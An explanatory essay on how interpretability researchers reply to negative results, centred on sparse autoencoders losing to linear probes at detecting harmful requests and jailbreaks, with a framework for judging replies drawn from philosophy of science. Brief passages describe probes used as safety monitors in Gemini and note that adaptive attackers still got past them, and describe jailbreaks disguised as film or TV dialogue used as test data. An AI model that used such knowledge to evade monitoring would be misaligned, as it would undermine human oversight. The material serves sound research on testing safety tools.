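# Replies to negative results in interpretability and oversight: which reinterpreted the finding and which made forecasts that were checked

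## The methods under dispute and what counts as a negative result

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model is doing from the numbers inside it, and oversight research looks for ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check. Other researchers then test the methods these fields produce. A negative result is a finding that a method does worse than its proponents claimed, does worse than a simple alternative, or is not what they thought it was. Proponents usually publish a reply. Some replies reinterpret the finding by accepting the data but drawing a different conclusion from them. Others forecast a result nobody has seen yet, and so could turn out wrong.

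A dispute from March 2025 shows why it matters whether a reply reinterprets a negative result or makes a forecast that can be checked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that sparse autoencoders, a method to which much of the field had devoted a lot of work, were worse at spotting harmful requests than linear probes, one of the simplest tools available. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepted the numbers but objected that the test was a poor one, because even a flawless sparse autoencoder might not have beaten the probes on it. That objection is very hard to check, because nobody has a flawless sparse autoencoder for a real model. If Marks had named a task on which sparse autoencoders would win, others could have run the experiment.

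### Activations, directions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These lists are the model's activations. In a small model such as Pythia-70M each list has 512 entries. Imagine a toy model in which it has three, and four requests that produce these activations:

| Request | Label | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
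|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | harmful | (3, 4, 2) | 5.0 |
| Help me forge a prescription | harmful | (4, 3, 0) | 4.8 |
| How do I feed my neighbour's dog? | harmless | (0, 0, 2) | 0.0 |
| Help me renew a prescription | harmless | (1, −1, 0) | −0.2 |

In the toy model, each activation is a point in three-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) separates harmful requests from harmless ones. We calculate how far an activation extends along this direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For the poisoning request, whose activation is (3, 4, 2), this gives 5: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2. Much of interpretability relies on the hypothesis that real models also store many of their concepts as directions.

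A linear probe is a classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With the weights above and an offset of −2.4, the poisoning request scores 0.93 and the feeding request 0.08. A probe that uses every entry is called a dense probe. Probes take almost no extra compute to run, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

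A good linear probe score shows that information is present in a model's activations and can be extracted linearly, but not that the model uses it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in which they trained probes to recover two known variables from a network's activations. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probes did as well on random, untrained weights as on trained ones. But the two variables accounted for about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations, compared with 99% in one trained under a penalty on large weights. The real models they went on to examine process images, so the results are more a reason for caution about probes on language models than direct evidence about them.

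### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which find only what someone has thought to label, sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rest on the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so the concepts' directions overlap and each entry mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary.

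It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into one number per latent, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximate copy of *x*. In the early version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, both parts share a matrix *M* whose rows are the latents' directions:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), and the copy is *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

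The toy model has four latents, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), and an offset *b* of −0.5 for each. The poisoning request (3, 4, 2) scores 5, 0, 2 and 0.2 along these directions. Adding the offset and then applying the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives 4.5, 0, 1.5 and 0. The decoder adds 4.5 times the first direction to 1.5 times the third, which gives (2.7, 3.6, 1.5). This copy differs from the original by (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), and the sum of the squares of these differences, 0.5, is the reconstruction error.

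Training pushes two quantities down together:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The second term adds up the latents' values, here 6, and α sets how heavily it counts. A higher α leaves fewer latents active and makes the copy worse. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the number of latents active at once, which is 2 in the example. Newer designs often limit L0 directly. A sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B may have 73,728 latents, with perhaps 100 to 200 active on any token.

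Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which a latent was active and write a description. A model then used only that description to predict where the latent would be active in other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity was the latent's interpretability score. The scores were mixed even among the few they printed. A latent labelled as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the last label didn't help predict the latent's activity.

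The loss doesn't measure whether the latents match the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such a match on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. One popular design, BatchTopK, accounted for about 67% of the variance, a respectable figure, but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, TopK found only 43%. The other three designs tested, including BatchTopK, found between 7 and 9%, almost all of them the most frequent directions. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's latents match the model's concepts.

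### Steering and contrast pairs

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The steering vector is usually the average activation over examples that have some property minus the average over examples that lack it. In the toy model, the harmful requests average (3.5, 3.5, 1) and the harmless ones (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the steering vector is (3, 4, 0). Adding it to the feeding request's activation, (0, 0, 2), gives (3, 4, 2), which is the activation of the poisoning request, and the later layers compute from that. A multiplier controls the strength, and a negative multiplier steers in the opposite direction. In practice, as in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), researchers add the scaled vector at every step while the model writes its answer.

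A sparse autoencoder instead lets one fix a single latent at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps: encode the activation, overwrite the latent, decode, and add back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Setting the first latent to zero on the poisoning request gives (0, 0, 1.5) from the decoder and (0.3, 0.4, 2) after the missing part is added back. The result is close but not equal to the feeding request. The leftover 0.3 and 0.4 lie along the harmful direction, and editing the latent cannot remove them because the autoencoder never captured them. Raising a latent can still have striking effects. In the *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration, Anthropic raised a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's answers began to dwell on the bridge.

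Contrast pairs isolate a property by keeping the rest of the text the same. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completed it once with "Yes" and once with "No", so that one version was true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and did the same for the "No" versions.

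Suppose the toy model gives (4, 2, 2) for "Yes" and (0, 0, 2) for "No" on the question about cats, and (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) on the same question about snakes. The averages are (4, 1, 2) for "Yes" and (0, 1, 2) for "No". Subtracting each answer's average puts both true statements at (0, 1, 0) and both false ones at (0, −1, 0). Burns and colleagues used such pairs in contrast-consistent search, a method that searches for a truth direction without labels. Pairs of opposite answers are also a common source of steering vectors. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair.

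### Baselines, test data and AUROC

A baseline is the simple alternative that a method must beat to show that it adds anything. A weak baseline makes the method look better than it is. The team that ran one of the largest tests of sparse autoencoders had wanted them to win, but wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept appearing and then disappearing once the team had looked hard for a strong baseline.

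How a probe compares with its rival depends on the data as well as the choice of rival. Researchers fit a probe on training data, use separate validation data to choose its settings, and hold back test data for the final score. In most of these disputes the score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0. The table above has two harmful and two harmless requests, which make four harmful-harmless pairs. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. If the same requests were used to produce the direction, this score is very little evidence that it would work on new ones.

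The same probe can be tested on four requests of a different sort. Two are harmful requests disguised as film dialogue, a common jailbreak (a wording meant to get a model to comply where it would normally refuse). One has the activation (2, 2, 1) and scores 2.8, and the other scores 4.6. The third asks for synonyms of the words in the poisoning request. It is harmless, but its activation is (2, 3.5, 2) and it scores 4.0. The fourth is harmless and scores 0.3. The probe now scores the synonym request above one of the harmful ones, so it correctly ranks three of the four pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, and its AUROC is 0.75.

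That was an out-of-distribution test, meaning the test data differed in kind from the training data. Smith and colleagues explain why such tests are needed by distinguishing three things a probe can pick up. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, and ordinary test data will expose it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original kind of data but breaks elsewhere, so only an out-of-distribution test can catch it. True signal holds in both kinds of data. Probes for truth are a standard example of failure on out-of-distribution data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that such probes failed even on negated statements. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar failure in a commercial product, where probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A new way of combining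 the scores of individual tokens helped with long prompts, but attackers who adapted to the probe still got past it.

### Four kinds of negative result

In the most straightforward kind of negative result, a simpler method does better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with five standard classifiers on 113 datasets and found no consistent gain from adding the sparse autoencoders. Such a result depends on the task and the baseline, which is why defenders often respond by proposing a different task.

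Sometimes a method finds something other than what its proponents claimed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search, which was supposed to reveal what the model knew about the review, had scored well on the ordinary prompts. With the added words, it dropped to chance on that question, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Accuracy on the ordinary prompts would not have revealed this problem.

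A success can also be an artefact, meaning that the method would have scored about as well with nothing there to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the latents' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, and interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Heap and colleagues point out that even a random network may pass on some structure from the text, which the autoencoder could then be describing correctly. Their random models did tend to yield latents tied to one or a few tokens, while latents from trained models responded more broadly in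 later layers. Still, the experiments show that a high average label score does not prove that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. Causal experiments can also produce artefacts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying part of an activation from one run to another can produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

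Finally, an effect may be real and still not carry over to new inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 datasets. In several of them, steering moved nearly half the inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended. Some vectors also lost much of their effect when the prompt changed in reasonable ways. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can be positive even when steering has the opposite effect on a large minority of inputs.

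One experiment can produce more than one of these kinds of negative result. In the Google DeepMind test, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method, mainly on out-of-distribution data, so a reply that addresses only the choice of comparison method does not account for the out-of-distribution result.

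## How to sort a reply: reinterpretation, repair or forecast

A single reply often mixes claims that could fail with claims that could not. Suppose a study finds that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder ranks harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85, while a linear probe scores 0.90. A proponent of sparse autoencoders accepts the numbers but replies that the probe scored higher by relying on shortcuts in the wording, and that sparse autoencoders are for exploring models, not for sorting requests. The proponent adds that a classifier with a larger dictionary now scores 0.91 on the same test, and predicts that the sparse autoencoder will beat the probe by at least 0.03 AUROC on requests in languages absent from both classifiers' training data.

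Only the last of these claims is about a result the proponent doesn't have yet. Interpretability researchers have begun to ask each other for more claims like it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

### Six steps and six verdicts

The same six steps apply to every reply:

1. State the negative claim with its method, task, baseline and model. "Sparse autoencoders don't work" is too loose to compare with later results. "On this model, a linear probe ranks harmful requests better than a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder" is specific enough.
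2. Date the reply and list what its author already knew, including unpublished results and any test data the author had seen.
3. Separate the reply into its parts. In the invented example, accepting the numbers is a concession and blaming shortcuts is a reinterpretation. Saying that sparse autoencoders are for exploring models is a scope restriction. The larger dictionary is a repair, and the claim about new languages is a forecast.
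4. Ask what result would count against each part. The proponent names none for the claim about shortcuts, but could have done so by removing the suspect words and saying in advance how far the probe's score would fall.
5. Find a later result that the author did not build the reply on. Note who produced it and against which baseline.
6. Record one verdict. A reply that contains a forecast takes its verdict from the forecast, and if there are several forecasts, each gets its own. Otherwise a repair takes precedence over a reinterpretation.

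| Verdict | When it applies | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation only | The reply has no new scores, and its author names no result that would count against it | The proponent stops after blaming the test |
| Repair on known data | Scores rose, but on data the author had while making the change | The proponent stops after reporting 0.91 |
| Forecast unchecked | Nobody has published a result that bears on the forecast | Nobody has tried the new languages |
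| Forecast passed | A check came out as the author said it would | The sparse autoencoder wins by 0.04 |
| Forecast failed | A check came out differently | The sparse autoencoder wins by only 0.01, or loses |
| Check inconclusive | A later result bears on the forecast but can't settle it | The test has only 30 requests, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance |

A critic who forecasts that the larger dictionary will also lose on new data follows the same steps and can fail in the same way.

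*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists its own predictions in a similar ledger as passed, failed or unscoreable. It never reclassifies an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a fail. The ledger includes a failure in the pilot experiment and four passes in one of the main experiments.

### Why a forecast might earn more credit

Philosophers of science use the term "accommodation" for fitting a theory to facts that are already known. Since the nineteenth century, they have argued about whether successful prediction is better evidence for a theory than accommodation. William Whewell thought it was, because a theory could hardly predict a surprising result by chance. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, applied the question to research programmes that develop over decades rather than to single theories.

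Lakatos held that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members keep, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when observations go against them. For sparse autoencoders, the core might be that a sparse dictionary can recover the concepts a model uses. The belt would include the size of the dictionary, the choice of layer and the training loss. Every programme meets failures, and Lakatos accepted adjustments to the belt but judged them by whether they led to new facts. He called a programme progressive if it predicted such facts. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after Halley's death. In a degenerating programme, theorists only invent explanations for facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most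 industrially developed society, and afterwards explained why it had come in Russia.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme counts as progressive only if it makes bold predictions that rival programmes don't make, and some of those predictions come true. If a critic and a proponent of sparse autoencoders expect the same result, that result doesn't favour the proponent. Lakatos set no deadline, though. He thought new programmes might take decades to produce anything, and he saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a degenerating one so long as its record stayed public.

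John Worrall, another philosopher of science, argues that timing doesn't matter. Astronomers had known about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, but Worrall thinks the explanation supports Einstein's theory at least as strongly as any of its new predictions, because Einstein had not needed the orbit to construct the theory. He objects to creationist accounts of the fossil record because creationists used the known facts to build them.

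The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an example from Worrall that shows what using a fact means. The theory that light is a wave doesn't fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from them. The theory with that wavelength fits the bands, but the physicist chose the wavelength to make it fit. If the theory with the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, it has passed a real test, because the physicist had nothing left to adjust.

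An old dataset can serve as a check on a reply if the author didn't use it to develop the reply. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that it is fairly easy to tell whether a prediction came before the evidence, but harder to tell whether a scientist used the evidence to build the theory. Since outsiders rarely know what evidence an author used, dates are a practical substitute.

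Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, explains why using the same data to build and support a hypothesis is sometimes a problem and sometimes not. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and would probably not fit so well if it were false. Mayo calls this the severity requirement. Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that catastrophes had struck the ancient world, violated this requirement. When a culture that otherwise kept records had no record of the catastrophes, Velikovsky said that it had suffered collective amnesia. He could say this of any such culture, whether or not its people had forgotten anything. The reply "Sparse autoencoders were never meant for this task" can violate the requirement in the same way if proponents use it after each failure and never say beforehand which tasks count.

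But Mayo also defends some of the explanations scientists have given for awkward data. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether its gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. One set of plates seemed to show that it did not. The astronomers concluded that the sun's heat had expanded a telescope mirror unevenly and ruined the images. They based this explanation on an analysis of the distortion on the plates, which could have shown that the mirror was fine. Robert Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that the plates were unreliable, while Mayo replies that they were suspect enough to discard. Whoever is right, the proponent in the invented example could do the equivalent by testing the probe with the shortcuts removed.

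*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's standard to software. It proposes a test that an algorithm will very probably fail if it isn't predicting what it is supposed to predict.

A repair raises a different worry, overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing a theory. If we know nothing else about their methods, Penny's success is a reason to think her theory captures a real pattern, while Annie's may fit noise.

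Sometimes we can look for overfitting directly. The Akaike score, one of the tools Hitchcock and Sober use, estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable settings

Suppose a method with two settings has a log-probability of −100, and a repaired version with eight settings has −96. Subtracting one per setting gives scores of −102 and −104. The repaired version fits the old data better, but we should expect it to do slightly worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what when we can calculate and compare both scores. Nobody can calculate them this neatly for a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, and readers of a reply seldom know how many versions its author tried. A successful forecast is most useful under those conditions.

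Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply these ideas to interpretability. They liken an explanation's fit to known data to a training-set score, and its success on later data to a test-set score. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that every small change to an explanation lowers its value. Their formula for this value, which resembles the Akaike score, is the log-probability the explanation gives to the known data minus the explanation's complexity. An excuse that someone could swap for another without loss would do badly by this standard.

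### The case that order makes no difference

Many philosophers think that predictions get too much credit. John Stuart Mill said that they impressed "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Whether a theory implies a fact doesn't depend on when someone wrote it down. Keynes thought predictions seem better because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. A lucky guess has no such reason behind it, so it gains no credibility from coming before the data.

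Colin Howson gave a simple counterexample to the view that data never support a hypothesis made to fit them. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of black and white tickets. We draw a ticket 1,000 times, noting its colour and putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. We then propose that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we based it entirely on them.

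A reinterpretation can also be true. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. When Copernicus published the theory in 1543, nobody could see any shift. Its defenders answered that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. This reply kept the theory and changed only what the missing shift was supposed to show. The defenders were right, but astronomers had no telescope good enough to detect the shift until 1838. Rejecting the reply because it came after the negative result would have been a mistake.

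Explaining data that already exist may even have an advantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that such data are less likely to have been manipulated or made up, because a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, use an example from climate science to argue that data used to calibrate a model can sometimes also help to confirm its predictions.

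In his best-known argument on the other side, the philosopher Patrick Maher compares two people. One watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, repeats the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. The other predicted all 99 correctly before the first toss, and also predicts heads next. Most of us would trust the second person. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in a billion billion billion, so that person almost certainly has a reliable method.

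Marc Lange then changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now the two people are about equally believable, because anyone can see the pattern. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), rejects Lange's explanation of the difference but agrees that the time order doesn't matter in itself.

On the strong view, prediction is better evidence in its own right, which Keynes and Howson deny. On the weak view, a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Even some critics of the strong view accept the weak one, and the six steps require only the weak one. "Reinterpretation only" therefore means that the author hasn't named a result that would have shown the reply to be false. A reply with this label may still be true, and readers don't need to wait for a forecast if they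 can examine the reinterpretation directly, as with Lange's alternating coin.

### How much a forecast should change our minds

Probability gives a way to calculate how much a passed forecast is worth. We start with the odds that the reply is right, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the reply is right ÷ probability of the result if it is wrong)

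Suppose we think the proponent's claim about sparse autoencoders is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the claim is right, the probability of a win on new languages is 0.8. If it is wrong, the sparse autoencoder could still win for some other reason, with probability 0.3. A win then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and raises our confidence from 50% to about 73%. A failure multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, and lowers our confidence to about 22%. Someone who began at 20% would end up at 40% after a win. One such win is useful evidence but not conclusive. A second, independent win of the same strength would raise the confidence of someone who began at 50% to about 88%.

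By contrast, a story that the proponent could have found for any outcome shouldn't change our opinion of the method. A resourceful author has perhaps a 95% chance of thinking of a plausible excuse for a bad result whether or not the method is sound, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1.

Howson's argument that order makes no difference leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose that before the study there was a 50% chance that sparse autoencoders were worse at the task, and a 50% chance that they were just as good but the test had one of ten equally likely flaws, any of which would produce the low score. The low score is equally likely in both cases, so each stays at 50%. But if the reply attributes the score to one particular flaw, that explanation has a probability of only 5%, and it is ten times as likely that sparse autoencoders are simply worse. Evidence for that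 flaw could reverse this, whether the evidence is new or comes from an old dataset.

The numbers in these examples are made up, and people on opposite sides of a dispute would choose different ones. The most important number is usually the probability of the result if the reply is wrong. If critics also expect the forecast to come true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a correct forecast is very weak evidence for the reply.

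### Hard cases

Some authors say they made their forecast in private. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the same evidence. To guard against this, researchers now often write their predictions in a file and record its hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits the file. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) gives a prediction of 0.435, give or take 0.03, for the point at which a group of language models changes its behaviour. The researchers logged the prediction with a time and a hash, but only in their own records. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), too, only the researchers' private repository records when they froze their plan.

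A hash published with the results shows that a copy of the file matches the original, but not that the original predates the experiment. Outsiders can confirm that only if they saw the hash beforehand. Missing files are also a problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists the outcome of every prediction its researchers registered, including the failures, but they are withholding ten of the frozen files for now. A forecast supported only by the author's own record still counts, with a note that there is no outside record. A forecast that first appears with its result and has no earlier record doesn't count, and the reply is sorted by the rest of its content.

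Other forecasts are too vague to test. "Sparse autoencoders will prove useful" is almost certain to come true for some task, whoever is right about the dispute. If the probability is 0.98 either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the outcome favors neither side. Similarly, early defenders of Copernicus could say that better instruments would reveal the shift of the stars, but unless they said how good the instruments had to be, failing to see the shift could not count against them. Such statements get the verdict "reinterpretation only".

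A forecast is harder to reinterpret after it fails if it includes a number. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability study, sets numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies automatic scoring of the labels that researchers give to parts of a model. For one comparison, it required a disagreement of at least 0.25 between two sets of data, as well as a statistical test. The result didn't meet this rule, and the paper reported it as "not shown".

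A repair may look successful only because it was chosen using the same test that scores it. Suppose a proponent tries 20 variants of a method, none of which is any better, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the variants are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The proponent may report the best variant in good faith without realising how weak the evidence is. A higher score on the original test therefore gets the verdict "repair on known data", even if the improvement is large. To turn the repair into a forecast, the proponent can freeze the chosen variant and predict its score on data that nobody has used.

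People often check their own forecasts. Their result still counts, but checking involves many small decisions that are easy to make in their own favour. Mayo describes an extreme case, in which a researcher keeps collecting data until the desired result appears. If such choices would produce a pass 60% of the time when the reply is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right, the likelihood ratio of a pass is only 1.5. Publishing the rules and code in advance reduces the room for this, as does holding back data. *Natural Ungrokking* set aside three training runs for a later replication and has left their results unexamined. A verdict of "forecast passed" should always include who ran the check.

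Finally, the baseline may change between the finding and the check. In the invented example, the linear probe scored 0.90 and the sparse autoencoder 0.85. Suppose that in a later study on the new languages, a sparse autoencoder scores 0.88 and a simple keyword filter 0.84. The check is inconclusive despite the 0.04 lead, because the forecast was about linear probes and nobody has tested one on the new languages. If the sparse autoencoder instead beats the linear probe by 0.04 but loses to a stronger method invented in the meantime, the forecast has passed. The loss is a new negative result, which the proponent can reply to separately.

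## Sparse autoencoders lose to linear probes: the finding and the first replies

Smith and colleagues wanted to test sparse autoencoders on a task that other people cared about and where sparse autoencoders might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful requests, including ones hidden in unfamiliar jailbreaks. A dense probe on a model such as Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 weights, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few of a sparse autoencoder's latents. The team reasoned that if the latents correspond to real concepts, a sparse probe should pick out the few relevant ones and keep working on new kinds of request.

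### The harmful-request test

The team took harmful requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. It hid some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as a prompt asking the model to act them out as a character in a TV show. It also turned some harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

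The training set had 4,046 examples, which included four of the jailbreaks, and the validation set had 1,014. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful text. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with public weights.

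| | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| AUROC lost by probing the original autoencoder's copy | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| AUROC lost by probing the copy from an autoencoder fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe made almost no mistakes, even on the out-of-distribution data, where it ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in only about one pair in a thousand. Probes that used a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on held-out examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse out of distribution. The team wrote that this was "the opposite of what we predicted".

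The team suspected its autoencoders were at fault because it had trained them on general text rather than the model's conversations, and it tried several obvious repairs before anyone replied. Fine-tuning the autoencoders (training them further) on chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new ones on chats from scratch did no better. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probes' own prompts to the fine-tuning data.

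For the last two rows of the table, the team trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's copy of each activation instead of the activation itself. Using the original autoencoder's copy lowered AUROC by 0.048 out of distribution, which means the probe misranked about one more pair in 20. The drop on familiar data was tiny. The copies had lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of request. Limiting the number of latents can't explain this, because these probes had no such limit.

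The data preparation favoured the dense probe. The team noticed that a sparse autoencoder latent for question marks separated the two collections very well, because only Alpaca contained questions and all the harmful examples were instructions. The team cleaned up such differences before the final test, so the autoencoder had helped to remove shortcuts that the dense probe might have relied on. The team thought it could probably have found them without the autoencoder, given more time.

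The team published its prediction only with the result, so a correct prediction would have earned no credit. It is easier to believe that the team really made the prediction because it failed, and researchers have little reason to invent a prediction that makes them look wrong. The team had also built the autoencoders itself and spent much of the previous year on them.

### More datasets and stronger baselines

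Kantamneni and colleagues had published a broader test a month earlier. Their 113 datasets included tasks as different as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They expected sparse probes to lose when clean data was plentiful, so they also made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the training labels, or changed the test data, for example by translating it.

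To test whether sparse probes added anything, they imagined a practitioner who trains five standard classifiers, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and records its score on the test data. The practitioner then adds sparse probes to the collection and repeats the process. The change in the test score is what the sparse probes contribute. With plenty of data, this procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked sparse probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, but the average score still didn't improve meaningfully.

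The procedure doesn't work when the validation data are unlike the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, for flipped labels and changed test data. The sparse probe was no better with flipped labels and was often worse on the changed data. They traced one of these failures to a latent for the phrase "living room", which had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

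A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels had been much more positive about sparse probes in *SAE Probing*. Across more than 60 datasets, they reported that sparse probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and on more than 60% of datasets when a large share of the labels was wrong. They called sparse probes "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit". The paper withdrew that conclusion, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains why.

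One reason was that they had at first picked whichever method had the higher test score, which a practitioner couldn't know in advance. Suppose two probes both have a true AUROC of 0.80, and luck independently moves each test score up or down by 0.02 with equal probability. The higher score will be 0.82 three times out of four and 0.78 otherwise, which averages 0.81. Adding the second probe seems to raise AUROC by 0.01, although it is no better than the first. When the researchers chose on validation data instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better.

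They had also used weak baselines. Most of their probes read only the last token of a prompt, and sparse probes of this kind beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the sparse probes read the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could read the whole prompt too. Kantamneni and colleagues think that a weak baseline may also explain why Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on a biology dataset. Or the dataset may be one of the few on which sparse probes do win, which they couldn't check without access to it. Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested checking whether logistic regression could reveal the same dataset faults that the latents had revealed, and it could.

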